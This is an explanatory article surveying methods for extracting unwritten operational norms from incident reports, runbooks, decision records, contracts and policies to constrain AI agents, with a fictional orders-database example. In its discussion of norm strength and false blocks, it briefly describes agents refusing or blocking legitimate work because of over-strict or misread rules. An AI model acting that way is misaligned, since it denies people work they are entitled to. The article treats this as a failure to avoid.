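# Extracting unwritten operational rules from organizational documents to constrain AI agents

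## What tacit operational norms are and where they leave traces

An operational norm is a standard of conduct that members of an organization expect one another to follow in their work. Policies and contribution guides state some of these norms, but many others are not written down as rules. Engineers learn them from colleagues or from the trouble that follows when somebody breaks one. This works tolerably among people who have worked together for years, but badly for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools by editing files, running commands or changing a database. An agent starts a task without that shared history unless someone supplies it. One way to supply it is to draw on text that people wrote for other purposes, such as incident reports, operating guides, notes on design decisions and code review comments.

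### Norms, rules and habits

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social pressure keeps norms in place, and they can work without being written down. An agent needs to know what is allowed as well as what is required or forbidden, because permissions limit more general rules. For example, "anyone may restart the test server" makes an exception to a general caution about restarts. Norms can also apply to only some members of a group. Many operational norms bind only the on-call engineer, who has to respond to faults during a given shift.

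A *tacit norm* is one that people follow and enforce although no document states it as a rule. A *rule* here is the written form of a norm that someone gives to an agent or to a check. A *check* is code, or a second model acting as judge, that tests an agent's action against a rule. A rule may misstate the norm it is based on.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stated norm and an unstated one. The contribution guide of Jinja, a templating library for Python, tells contributors to add a changelog entry with every code change. In Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models, the existing code repairs certain malformed characters and retries the encoding, and a comment explains why. The paper treats this as implicit evidence of a norm that new encoding code should do the same. Coding agents submitted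 changes that broke these norms but passed every functional test, 171 for Jinja and 18 for Tiktoken.

Telling a norm from a habit is harder. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed an answer in 1961, which *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) restates as two conditions. Enough members of a group must regularly do the thing, and enough of them must treat the pattern as a standard for judging conduct. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. For example, most people walk across a street rather than skip, and most cross at the crosswalk. Skipping is only unusual, but crossing elsewhere may draw criticism.

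Logs and version histories can show that engineers deploy new code before noon, but not whether an afternoon deployment would bother anyone. Evidence of that comes mostly from what people write, such as a reviewer's objection, an apology in a chat channel, or a line in a report saying that somebody should have waited.

G. J. Warnock raised a well-known difficulty for Hart's account in 1971, using a cricket example that later philosophers adapted to baseball. Fielders move closer to home when a weak player is at bat. Players and fans approve of this and criticize fielders who stay back, so both of Hart's conditions hold, yet no rule of baseball requires it. Most philosophers who have discussed the case in print think it refutes Hart's account. Kaplan disagrees, and notes that Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green had already replied that there is a rule here, but it is unspoken and outside the official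 rulebook.

Operations work has many such cases. Experienced engineers watch the error graphs for a while after a deployment and think less of colleagues who don't, but even they may not know whether watching is required. A recovered norm therefore needs a *strength*, which records whether it is a requirement, a recommendation or only an observed habit. An agent that mistakes a recommendation for a requirement will refuse work that a sensible colleague would approve.

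Colleagues may also hold different norms without realizing it. In *Encoding Team Standards*, Garg (2026) recalls two senior engineers on one project who had different thresholds for calling a security problem "critical". They reviewed different pull requests (proposed code changes), so they didn't notice the difference until the team tried to write a shared instruction for its AI tools. This is a single anecdote, but the same thing could happen wherever a standard stays unspoken.

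### What people could write down and what they cannot

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People recognize a face at a glance, although any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time assembled a suspect's likeness from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, but the picture could serve only as one clue among others. If all operational know-how were of this type, it could not be recovered by reading documents.

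Much tacit operational knowledge is what the sociologist Harry Collins calls relational. He distinguishes it from two other kinds. Somatic knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society and its sense of what is fitting. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. This knowledge can be made explicit, at least a bit at a time. The senior engineer in Garg's account, who rejects a change within moments of seeing it, has a good deal of relational knowledge, since she can give her reasons if someone asks.

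Recoverable norms come from this relational knowledge. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing what AI assistants remember of their users' work across an organization, likewise aims only at "residues" of relational knowledge and treats the somatic and collective kinds as inherently out of reach. Collins, by contrast, thinks people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, and says only that, as far as anyone can foresee, they cannot do the same for collective knowledge. The difference hardly matters for work with documents, since few engineers write either kind into an incident report.

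Polanyi also points out that when teaching succeeds only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, the teacher has not fully defined what to do. For example, the written instruction "Avoid risky changes at busy times" records only part of the knowledge, because the reader must still judge which changes are risky and when the system is busy.

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has studied the same gap between customers and analysts. *Unknown Knowns* (2011) lists four ways people withhold what they know. They may withhold it deliberately to gain an advantage, or accidentally because they do not see its value. They may try to share it but fail to find the words, or they may not realize that they know it. Accidental withholding is probably the most promising for extraction, because people may still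 mention in passing a fact they consider unimportant.

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge more exactly, adapting a framework by Gervasi and colleagues. Knowledge is tacit when it is relevant to the project and the customer has it, but the customer cannot express it properly and instead says something related from which the analyst cannot infer it. In one of their interviews, an art historian talked about archives of photographs of paintings without mentioning that many of the photographs existed only on paper. The analyst found this out by asking which file format they were in.

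An analyst cannot ask a document a follow-up question. In 34 arranged interviews, the analyst marked 232 fragments of speech as ambiguous. Following up an ambiguity brought out something unsaid in all but 9% of cases with computer scientists and 4% with experts from other fields. Ferrari and colleagues did the scoring themselves and warn against drawing general conclusions from the figures. The method depended on a live customer. Someone who extracts norms from a three-year-old report has only the text, and must either find a person to ask or leave the gap open.

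Some unwritten norms barely appear in prose. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent tasks from KoCo-Bench, a benchmark of programming in specialized domains, and it solved 19.1% at the first attempt. Supplying the source code of everything the correct solution depended on raised that by a fifth, to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of domain knowledge from the repository brought a relative gain of only 4.8%. In one failed task, the agent converted passages of text into vectors for a search engine. The project wraps search queries in a special template before converting them, so the passages need the same template, but the codebase doesn't document this requirement. The agent's code ran without error but failed every test. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and stronger models may well infer more from the same code.

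Nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested that it had noticed a gap. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) stresses that autonomous agents cannot ask for clarification in conversation as people do. That seems to be only part of the problem, because even if developers let an agent ask a person questions, it will do so only when something prompts a question.

### Postmortems, runbooks and decision records

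A *postmortem* is a report on an incident: what happened, why, and what the organization will do to prevent a repeat. The engineers who handled the incident usually write it within days, for their colleagues and managers and sometimes for customers. Norms appear in it indirectly, when the writer explains why an act was considered a mistake by mentioning what people ordinarily do. In *About Norms and Causes*, Kayser and Nouioua studied drivers' reports of car crashes and observed that texts generally describe a departure from a norm without stating the norm, and that writers tend to play down their own responsibility. Many software organizations ask for "blameless" postmortems, which avoid finding fault with individuals. This probably makes the reports more candid, but it also removes some of the criticism that could help a reader tell a norm from a habit.

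A *runbook* is a step-by-step guide for operating a system or handling a known fault. The people who built or run the system write it for an on-call colleague who may be tired and may not know the system well. Its steps are short commands, like those in a rulebook, but the author rarely spells out exceptions, who may carry out a step, or when the step stops applying, because they expect the reader to notice when a fault differs from the one described.

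A *decision record* is a short dated document that states a design decision, its context and its consequences. Architects or senior engineers write it so that their successors know why the system looks as it does. When teams change their minds, they commonly write a new record and leave the old one unchanged. If a record contains norms of conduct, they appear among the consequences, often as plain statements of fact.

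Many business documents were not written for machines, as Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*. They give an example involving invoices. A standard operating procedure allows price deviations below €250 for preferred suppliers, but a separate procurement policy sends every deviation on medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount. A clerk who knows the company would apply both rules, but an agent that has retrieved only the procedure could approve an invoice that should go to compliance review. The exception among common documents is the *instruction file*, a text file such as AGENTS.md that people write in a code repository to tell coding agents how to work there.

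### An invented example: the orders database

The online shop in this example and its three documents are fictional. The shop keeps its orders in one database table. A schema migration is a change to the structure of such a table. A replica is a copy of the main database, and its lag is the delay before changes to the main database reach it.

- Runbook, 2023: "If the replica's lag passes 30 seconds, restart the replica."
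- Postmortem, March 2025: "A schema migration begun at 18:40 locked the orders table for 11 minutes and checkout failed. We normally leave orders alone until the evening rush is over. Nobody had told the on-call lead."
- Decision record, January 2026: "We are moving orders to a managed cluster with online schema changes. Operators no longer restart replicas by hand."

Only the runbook contains anything written as a rule. The postmortem contains one possible tacit norm about evening changes to the orders table, and perhaps a second, that whoever starts a migration tells the on-call lead first. "Normally" could describe a habit, but the failed checkout and the remark about the on-call lead suggest a norm. The author does not say when the rush ends. The reason for waiting may have disappeared by 2026, because online schema changes leave a table usable while they run. The decision record also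 directly contradicts the runbook.

### Norm records and how to score them

A sentence from a report is awkward to compare, update or enforce, so most methods convert it into a *norm record*. The record contains who is bound; the act and whether it is required, forbidden or permitted; the norm's scope (the systems, files, people or times it governs); its condition and exception; and its strength. It also includes the source, date and reason.

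Before AI agents, the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom sorted institutional statements into shared strategies, norms and rules in *A Grammar of Institutions*. A shared strategy gives the actor, the aim and the conditions; a norm adds a "must", "must not" or "may"; and a rule also adds a penalty. Their "rule" is narrower than a rule for an agent, which need not mention a penalty. The records used by He and colleagues contain the governed behavior, the artifacts it covers, an activation condition and any exception, along with evidence and strength. Kirchdorfer and colleagues separate applicability, action and purpose. Without the purpose, nobody can tell whether a norm still makes sense after the system changes.

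The 2023 runbook line gives this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Not stated; presumably the operator on call |
| Required, forbidden or permitted | Required |
| Act | Restart the replica |
| Scope | "The replica"; the author assumes the reader knows which |
| Condition | Lag above 30 seconds |
| Exception | None stated |
| Strength | Requirement by its wording; possibly only a recommended first step |
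| Source and date | Runbook, 2023 |
| Reason | Not stated |

Even an explicit instruction leaves several fields empty or open to guesswork.

Two measures describe how well an extraction went. *Precision* is the share of extracted norms that are correct. *Coverage*, also called recall, is the share of the team's actual norms that the extraction recovered. If a program returns 50 norms and 43 are correct, its precision is 86%, which is also the figure He and colleagues report for a sample of their system's output. If the team has 100 norms, coverage is 43%. In practice nobody has the full list of a team's tacit norms, so researchers measure coverage against a reference set they have compiled, and norms missing from that set do not count.

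A *false block* is a legitimate action that a wrong or overly broad rule stops. Precision does not predict how often this happens because it is measured over norms, not actions. One bad rule about a table that agents change every hour can do more harm than ten bad rules about systems that nobody touches. In the shop, a ban on evening migrations could stop harmless changes every day if it stayed in force after the old database was gone.

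To turn documents into constraints on an agent, a person or a model first finds the passages relevant to conduct, records them as structured norms, and infers the norms that the text only implies. The next step is to resolve conflicts between sources and remove expired norms. Developers then give the agent the rules as text or compile them into checks, testing them before they take effect.

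## Finding and structuring the rules that documents do state

Recovering the rules that working documents already state takes two steps. *Detection* separates sentences that state a rule from those that only describe or explain. *Structuring* fills in the fields of the norm record from each rule sentence. Researchers long did both with hand-written grammar rules and small classifiers, mostly on contracts and policies. Since about 2023, they have increasingly prompted language models instead.

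The runbook line from the orders database, "If the replica's lag passes 30 seconds, restart the replica," shows why neither step is trivial. It contains no "must" or "shall" that a program could search for. Its main verb is an imperative, but a search for imperatives would also return lines that aren't rules, such as "see the dashboard for details." A reader recognizes the line as a rule because it joins a condition to a command and appears in a runbook.

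The "if" clause gives the condition, and the rest of the line gives the act. But the line's norm record already had gaps, such as who should act. The condition is also incomplete, because the wording doesn't settle whether one reading of 31 seconds is enough or the lag has to stay high for a while. A careful extractor leaves such gaps open instead of guessing.

### Telling rules from description

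Policies are the easiest texts for rule detection because their writers choose modal verbs with some care. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. Hand-tuned text patterns distinguished rules from other sentences with an F1 score of 0.898. (F1 combines precision and coverage, and is high only when both are.) Mistral 7B, a small language model, reached 0.963 without training on the university's documents.

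However, the model received only 461 of the 1,663 sentences, because a filter first discarded every sentence that lacked a marker of obligation or permission. Without the filter, the job did not finish within two hours on a consumer graphics card. The filter would probably have discarded the runbook line too.

A detector usually also classifies each rule it finds by type. Mistral labeled 86.9% of 443 rules correctly, but it got only 49 of 75 permissions right and mislabeled 22 of the other 26 as obligations. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute these errors to the two meanings of "may". "Operators may restart the replica" gives permission, while "the replica may fall behind after a restart" describes a possibility. If an extractor records the permission as an obligation, an agent will treat an optional restart as compulsory.

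The model's average F1 across rule types fell from 0.810 on university policies to 0.370 on 200 clauses from lease contracts, where its F1 for permissions was 0.038. Leases grant permissions in phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model took "shall" to mean an obligation. A larger current model would probably make this mistake less often. Still, university policies and leases are both formal prose, and a runbook differs more from either than they do from each other.

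A simple statistical classifier, trained on labeled sentences from the same university, scored 90.3% there, beating the language model. Labeling a few hundred sentences from an organization's own documents may therefore be worthwhile, if only to measure how well a model reads them.

Work on contracts relied on wording in much the same way before language models became dominant. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) mentions a 2018 neural network by Chalkidis and colleagues that learned which words signal obligations and prohibitions in contracts. DeonticBERT (2023) has a model fill a blank with a word typical of one kind of norm and then converts that word into a label. Requirements engineers have trained similar classifiers to find sentences that bind a software supplier. For privacy policies, Kaewsawee and colleagues cite PAPEL, which prompts a language model to reason step by step and labels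 clauses with an F1 of 80%. These systems can't be ranked because their tasks and texts differ too much.

### Filling the fields with a parser

*Extracting Formal Models from Normative Texts* (Camilleri, Gruzitis and Schneider, 2017) uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence, to draft C-O Diagrams. Each box in this formal notation contains an obligation, permission or prohibition with its agent, action and constraints. The subject of the sentence becomes the agent, and the verb and object become the action. "Must" signals an obligation, "may" a permission, and an added "not" a prohibition. Other heuristics put phrases beginning with "before" or "until" in a time field and "if" clauses in a condition field.

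The researchers wrote these rules from the first ten sentences of each of four documents and tested them on the next ten. F1 was 0.86 for a university's PhD regulations, 0.69 for an equipment rental agreement, 0.51 for GitHub's terms of service and 0.49 for Facebook's. Forty sentences are too few for firm conclusions, and the team picked out the relevant sentences by hand, so the test did not measure detection. The scores cover only subject, verb, object and modality (whether the act is required, permitted or forbidden). Camilleri and colleagues left out times and conditions because these are too unstructured and will always need some editing. That omission is a serious gap for runbooks, because a rule about restarting a database is useless or dangerous without its condition.

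Many of the errors came from sentences whose grammar doesn't match their meaning. For example, GitHub "reserves the right" to modify or end a user's access to its programming interface, which means it may do so, but the tool extracted "reserve" as the act and "right" as its object. The tool also could not skip irrelevant sentences, such as one inviting the reader to learn more from a data policy.

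*A Web-Based Tool for Analysing Normative Documents in English* (Camilleri, Haghshenas and Schneider, 2017) describes a system that uses the same parser, but in which a person corrects the extracted table before using it. In the paper's example, a set of rules for a university course, the tool classified "Students need to register" as a statement of fact, with "need" as the verb, and omitted the deadline. It also failed to classify the modality of a rule that graders "should" return work within a week.

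With the corrected table, a user can check claims that a text search cannot, such as whether a student must register before day 5. The program converts the rules into a model with clocks and searches for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but breaks the claim. It found one in which the student registers on day 6, because the rules allow seven days.

The fields in this work closely resemble those of Crawford and Ostrom's institutional grammar. Political scientists long coded laws into that grammar by hand, and attempts to automate the coding have relied on the same kind of parsing.

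Security researchers took on the narrower task of extracting access-control rules. These rules specify who may do what to which data, so an extractor has few fields to fill. In 2012 Xiao and colleagues matched sentences from use cases, which are short descriptions of how people use a system, against grammatical patterns that typically express such rules. Slankas and Williams first classified each sentence by its similarity to labeled ones, then extracted the user, the action and the data. Access-control rules matter for agents because they determine who may run a command, but they rarely express norms such as waiting until the evening rush is over.

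### Contract clauses and ChatGPT

A language model can work from a description of the fields instead of grammar rules. In *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, Haque and Singh (2024) gave ChatGPT definitions of four types of norm. Each norm links a subject, the party it applies to, with an object, the party it is owed to or comes from.

- A commitment obliges the subject to bring about a result.
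- A prohibition forbids the subject to bring it about.
- An authorization allows it.
- A power allows the subject to change the norms themselves, for example by canceling an order and so ending the other side's duty to deliver.

The norm also has an antecedent, which is the condition that brings it into force, and a consequent, which is the result.

The distinction between authorization and power also applies to operational rules. "Engineers may use the test server" is only an authorization because it changes nobody else's duties, while "The on-call lead may freeze deployments" grants a power because everyone else must stop deploying after a freeze. Recording both rules only as "permitted" loses this difference.

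Haque and Singh took 150 clauses about termination and change of control from CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts in which legal experts have marked the important passages. They drew 100 at random and used words such as "unless" and "upon" to pick another 50 with difficult logic. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, set to give nearly the same answer each time. With early prompts, the model often named the right parties but put them in the wrong roles. Spelling out the direction of each norm type reduced this error, while rephrasing the prompt made little difference.

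The study lists kinds of error with examples but gives no accuracy score. ChatGPT often added a commitment to a clause that contained only an authorization, so that a party that may terminate also appeared to be obliged to. It dropped both the date and the 30 days from an agreement that runs until a stated date unless someone ends it on 30 days' notice. It sometimes split clauses with "and" or "or" in the wrong place, so that half of a condition ended up as the result. In one clause it expanded "VS", which stood for the company VirtualScopics, to "Vendor Services". It also left fields empty, which is correct when a clause has no condition but wrong when the model has failed to find one.

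Even the study's example of a success is debatable. One clause lets a company called Rogers terminate an agreement on 60 days' notice, and ChatGPT labeled it an authorization. Haque and Singh count this as correct, although by their own definition termination is usually a power. If the people who defined the categories can apply them inconsistently to an easy clause, some of the errors in any such evaluation will be disagreements about the labels.

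GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models surely make fewer of these mistakes. The list is still useful for reviewing extracted rules, because a record that omits a notice period or turns a permission into a duty can still look plausible.

### Connecting a rule to real systems

Field values in ordinary English are not enough for a program. If the record says "the replica", something has to link those words to a particular machine. Kaewsawee and colleagues did the equivalent for university policies in two stages. A language model first turns each rule into a logical formula. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes

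∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))

which means that for every x, if x is a student, then it is obligatory (O) that x registers before classes. Fixed rules then translate the formula into SHACL, a language for checking whether data meet given constraints. Here the check demands at least one registration entry for each student.

The first stage produced a valid formula for 351 of the 443 rules. The failures were mostly long sentences with several clauses or embedded bullet points, and a manual review found none that the logic could not have expressed. For those 92 rules, the program translated the English directly into SHACL. Kaewsawee and colleagues tested 69 of the resulting checks on made-up cases that should pass or fail, and the checks achieved an F1 of 0.866. This was not an independent test, because the same project had produced the reference answers, the vocabulary and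 the checks.

The model had more trouble with property names than with logic. It invented plausible English names, such as "transfersData", that matched nothing in the official vocabulary. On 15 rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, only one name matched exactly. When the model had to choose from a list of valid names, and a further step corrected near misses, 11 matched. In a separate run, the model was offered the ten most similar names found by searching the vocabulary, and 9 of 15 matched. The difference between 9 and 11 was not statistically significant.

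In operations, the list of valid names would be an inventory of services, tables and teams. Most fairly large companies have one, though it may be out of date. An extractor that must pick from this list can't invent a replica, but it can still pick the wrong one.

### Turning troubleshooting guides into procedures

Most work on operational documents has instead aimed to automate the procedures they describe, such as those in a troubleshooting guide (a runbook for diagnosing one class of fault). Researchers in this area study which step comes next, but seldom whether a step is compulsory.

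In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied guides at Microsoft, which had more than 50,000. Their program first sorts each statement into one of seven types, such as a database query, a script command or an instruction in plain language. A small neural network learns to judge whether two statements are of the same type, so it needs few labeled examples. Its accuracy was 0.89. For each type, another program then writes a short parser from a few examples of input and desired output. Across 50 guides, the parsers extracted the parts of statements with a precision of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.91.

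Most of that work concerns commands and queries, whose syntax is regular. For sentences with "if", AutoTSG marks the grammatical clauses and stores one as the condition and one as the action. One example is "If you need to force the file sync, you can use ForceSync parameter". The result has no field for how binding the instruction is, so the "can" that makes the parameter optional is stored only as a word inside the action.

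Later systems use language models for the same conversion. *Nissist* (2024) breaks guides and incident histories into executable steps that an assistant can retrieve one at a time. *LLexus* turns a whole guide into a self-contained workflow that a program can run.

In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a language model converts a guide into a graph. Each node is a step, and each arrow leads to a possible next step, with a condition where one applies. On 15 guides from Microsoft, the model identified steps with an F1 of 99.4% and arrows with an F1 of 93.5%, sometimes adding connections that did not exist. The conditions matched the reference in 91.8% of cases, and the typical error was to oversimplify them. For an agent's rules, errors in conditions are the most harmful, because an oversimplified condition makes a rule apply too often or too rarely.

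A language model drafted the reference graphs, which experienced engineers then corrected, and a language model also judged whether conditions matched. Both uses of a language model may slightly favor the system. The graphs did help agents diagnose incidents. With GPT-4.1, StepFly's agents followed the right path to the right diagnosis in 94% of runs on 80 past incidents. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, did so in 71%, and TaskWeaver, which divides planning and coding between two agents, in 80%. StepFly's agents only diagnose, and engineers review the conclusions before changing anything.

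However, engineers had revised the 15 guides for clarity beforehand. Before that revision, Mao and colleagues had examined 92 guides from nine teams line by line and concluded that most were unfit for automation as written. The largest group of defects, 37%, concerned clarity, mainly missing descriptions of what to do and conditions that nobody could measure. Another 27% concerned database queries, which often contained a fixed time range from an earlier incident.

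In the same study, about 46% of the guides contained steps that could run at the same time but were written in sequence. An author has to put steps in some order, so the order is often arbitrary. An extractor that records "check the upstream service only after checking recent deployments" as a rule is probably adding a requirement that does not exist. Whether the order matters usually depends on facts about the system that are not in the guide, so Mao and colleagues asked engineers to identify the independent steps.

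### Procedures written for agents

Extraction works best on text written for agents to read. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that tells an agent how to do one kind of job. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) converts skills into programs that run the prescribed steps in order and call a model only where judgment is necessary. A language model first lists the requirements, recording the source passage for each, its conditions, and whether it is required, optional or prohibited. A second pass compares the list with the source and has the model add anything missing, including exceptions.

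They tried this on 11 public skills for regulated work, such as handling medical records. Programs compiled by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 retained every mandatory requirement on a list that GPT-5 had drafted and experts had reviewed, and those compiled by GPT-5.6-Sol retained 97.5%. GPT-5 also judged the results. The figures measure coverage of the requirements that applied to three test tasks per skill, not how many requirements the models invented. The results still suggest that current models rarely overlook a mandatory rule when the text states it plainly.

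Some systems don't read prose at all. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) converts the procedures for 830 tasks into programs without a language model, but it starts from dependency trees that already contain the conditions, and few operations teams have anything similar.

Ordinary business procedures leave out much that a program needs. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, give the example of an expense policy with a $250 threshold that leaves unclear what happens at exactly $250. They generate a skill from the written procedure, let a developer correct it, and compare the two versions to find what the developer knew and the document omitted. They then add clarifications, exceptions and business rules to the procedure and put technical details in a separate file, which the system can reuse when the procedure changes.

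On eight workflows adapted from examples on the job site Indeed, the share of regenerated skills that a language model judged equivalent to the corrected ones rose from 12% to 58%. But the judge had seen a report that classified the extracted items in advance. Without that report, the share was 29%. The true benefit of the recovered knowledge is probably closer to the smaller gain, and even at 58%, many skills did not match.

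### Rules in decision records

Researchers have done far less work on finding and structuring rules in decision records than in contracts or troubleshooting guides, and they have published few scores. Searching for modal verbs or imperatives is a poor way to find rules in decision records. The record in the orders example uses neither: "We are moving orders to a managed cluster with online schema changes. Operators no longer restart replicas by hand."

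The first sentence announces a plan. It doesn't require anyone to take a particular action, but it changes which systems other rules apply to. The second is phrased as a statement, so the parser-based method above would most likely classify it as a declaration. A colleague would probably read it as an instruction to stop restarting replicas. It could also mean only that the managed service now restarts them, which would make a manual restart unnecessary but not forbidden. Because the text supports both readings, the extractor should record the act, mark its strength as unclear and keep the exact wording for a person to judge.

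"We decided" raises a similar problem. "We decided to use one message queue for all services" describes a past event, but its purpose is to bind future work. The section a sentence appears in is often a better clue than its verb. A sentence under "Decision" or "Consequences" is more likely to bind someone than the same sentence under "Context", which covers the situation and the rejected options. Many records also have a status such as "proposed" or "accepted", which an extractor should copy because a proposed decision does not bind anyone yet.

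When one policy rule makes an exception to another, Kaewsawee and colleagues' program stores an explicit link to show that the first overrides the second. It stored 12 such links for the university. This feature would also suit decision records. The orders record overrides the runbook line in the same way, but it never mentions the runbook, so an extractor would have to compare the two to find the connection.

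### From formal text to operational text

The table shows how the runbook line would look in the formats of six of these projects. The entries were worked out by hand from the published descriptions, not generated by the systems.

| Format | "If the replica's lag passes 30 seconds, restart the replica." |
|---|---|
| Camilleri and colleagues | Verb: restart. Object: replica. Condition: if the replica's lag passes 30 seconds. Subject and modality: blank |
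| Haque and Singh | Commitment. Antecedent: lag passes 30 seconds. Consequent: replica restarted. Subject and object: not specified |
| Kaewsawee and colleagues | ∀x (Replica(x) ∧ LagOver30(x) → O(Restart(x))) |
| Shetty and colleagues | Condition: "the replica's lag passes 30 seconds". Action: "restart the replica" |
| Mao and colleagues | Step "check the lag", with an arrow labeled "over 30 seconds" to the step "restart the replica" |
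| Dantanarayana and colleagues | Required step with its condition and a link to the line in the runbook |

All six formats can hold the condition and the act. The formula looks the most exact, but it covers every replica in the company, while the author wrote about only one. A logical formula needs a definite scope, so the translation added one that was not in the text. The formats with blanks are less tidy but more faithful to the text.

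Results from contracts and policies therefore apply only partly to operational rules. The same fields work, since operational rules also have an actor, an act and a condition, but methods that depend on modal verbs will probably miss most runbook steps. Language models handle imperatives better, as the step extraction in StepFly shows, but the published scores come from texts that someone had already cleaned, selected or written for the purpose. Scores on an untouched runbook would presumably be lower, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

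Better models will help with misreading more than with missing content, which is what engineers complain about most. Of the 428 comments that Shetty and colleagues collected on Microsoft's guides, 32% concerned missing information, 11% errors and 7% outdated content. At Amazon Web Services, D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, asked the operators of one service what was wrong with their runbooks. The top complaints were too little documentation, poor organization and vagueness.

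D'Antonio and Xie then had an agent compare its first advice on each incident with what eventually resolved it, and suggest edits to the runbook. In the first eight weeks, before the agent began suggesting edits, the runbooks grew from about 61,000 to 76,000 words. A rough statistical measure of how specific the text was stayed almost flat in that period and fell slightly in the next period. D'Antonio and Xie do not put much weight on the measure, but adding text does not guarantee clearer conditions.

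Finding the gaps before extracting anything may be more effective. Mao and colleagues built a tool that marks defects in a guide, such as an unmeasurable condition or an unclear next step. It found 78% of the defects that human reviewers had marked, and 85% of its warnings were correct. Nakayama and colleagues have a model check each procedure for a clear trigger, inputs, steps, output and error handling, and prompt a person for whatever is missing. For the runbook line, such a tool should prompt an engineer on the team to specify which replica, how long the lag must last and what to do if a restart doesn't help, which the engineer could probably do in a minute.

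## Inferring unstated norms from incident reports

Postmortems describe breaches and seldom state the norms behind them, so an extractor has to work backwards from the breach.

Two decades ago, Kayser and Nouioua devised a way to infer unstated norms from drivers' accident reports. They start from the question "Why did this happen?" Any event has countless causes, but people who explain an abnormal event name only one or two, and they tend to name whatever broke a norm. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, someone lights a cigarette and an explosion follows. People would blame a gas leak if this happened in a house, but they would blame the smoker if it happened in an oil refinery. Both places had a flame and something flammable, but people expect houses to be free of gas and refineries to be free of lit cigarettes.

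### Basic and derived anomalies

One driver swerved to avoid a child who had run into the street, and hit a parked car. The driver broke the norm of keeping control of one's vehicle. But breaking that norm can explain almost every accident, and this driver broke it only to obey a more important norm, to avoid harming people. The abnormal event was the child running into the street, so the norm worth recording is that people must not rush into the road. Kayser and Nouioua call the abnormal event that starts an accident the *basic anomaly*, and anything that goes wrong because of it a *derived anomaly*.

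They define the basic anomaly with a formula:

MUST-DO(p, A, t) ∧ ABLE-TO-DO(p, A, t) ∧ ¬HOLDS(p, A, t+1) → basic anomaly

Nouioua's *Why did the accident happen?* uses one formula for cases where agent A had to do p at moment t and was able to, but p is not true at the next moment. If A had to do p but couldn't, the anomaly is derived, and the search continues for whatever took the ability away. A second formula covers outside events that nobody could reasonably foresee, such as unexpected gravel or oil on the road. In these cases there may be no broken norm to find.

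In one simple report, a driver stopped to let a fire engine through, and the car behind ran into his. The writer doesn't mention any duty, so the researchers' rules supply it. When a car stops, the car following it must stop too, and a driver in control of a car can stop it. The collision shows that the second car didn't stop, which completes the formula.

In other reports, the norm was violated before the visible failure. Kayser and Nouioua, in *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, analyze a driver's account of turning right and meeting a Mr. L, whose car was partly in the driver's lane. The driver was going slowly and stopped at once. Mr. L was going too fast to do the same, so his failure to stop is only a derived anomaly. Since stopping in time requires a low speed, the rules place his duty earlier, when he could still have slowed down. Operational incidents often have this form, because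 the damage tends to come after the last moment when anyone could have prevented it.

### How well the method worked

Kayser and Nouioua first analyzed 73 reports by hand, wrote 74 rules and defaults, and carried out the derivations by hand. A default is a rule that applies unless the text contradicts it. In *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, they used about 100 rules to find the right anomaly in 60 reports, but called the result "not meaningful yet" because they had written the rules after reading those reports.

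Nouioua and Nicolas report in *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics* that a later program, with about 200 rules, gave the expected cause for all 60 texts, taking at most 30 seconds for each. These same texts shaped the rules, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the program would handle new ones. The researchers also prepared the program's input by hand, because the part that would turn French sentences into logic was unfinished.

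The selection of reports also helped. In *Une expérience de sémantique inférentielle*, Nouioua and Kayser say they kept only reports from which an ordinary reader could tell what the writer considered the cause. They expected new reports to lower the score, if only because of unfamiliar words and phrases, but thought the reasoning itself was fairly robust. All these results predate the project's long journal article, Kayser and Nouioua (2009), *From the Description of an Accident to its Causes*.

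People discovered the norms by reading reports and asking why each accident had happened. The program tested whether those norms were enough to explain the accidents, so even a perfect score on new reports would not have shown that it could discover norms. A language model can now do the reading, but it needs the same background knowledge as a human reader. Nearly everyone knows how people are supposed to drive, but a model has general knowledge of how engineers work, not of one team's customs. If someone asks it why checkout failed at the shop, it may give the answer that engineers should test migrations on a copy first, even if nobody there has ever done so.

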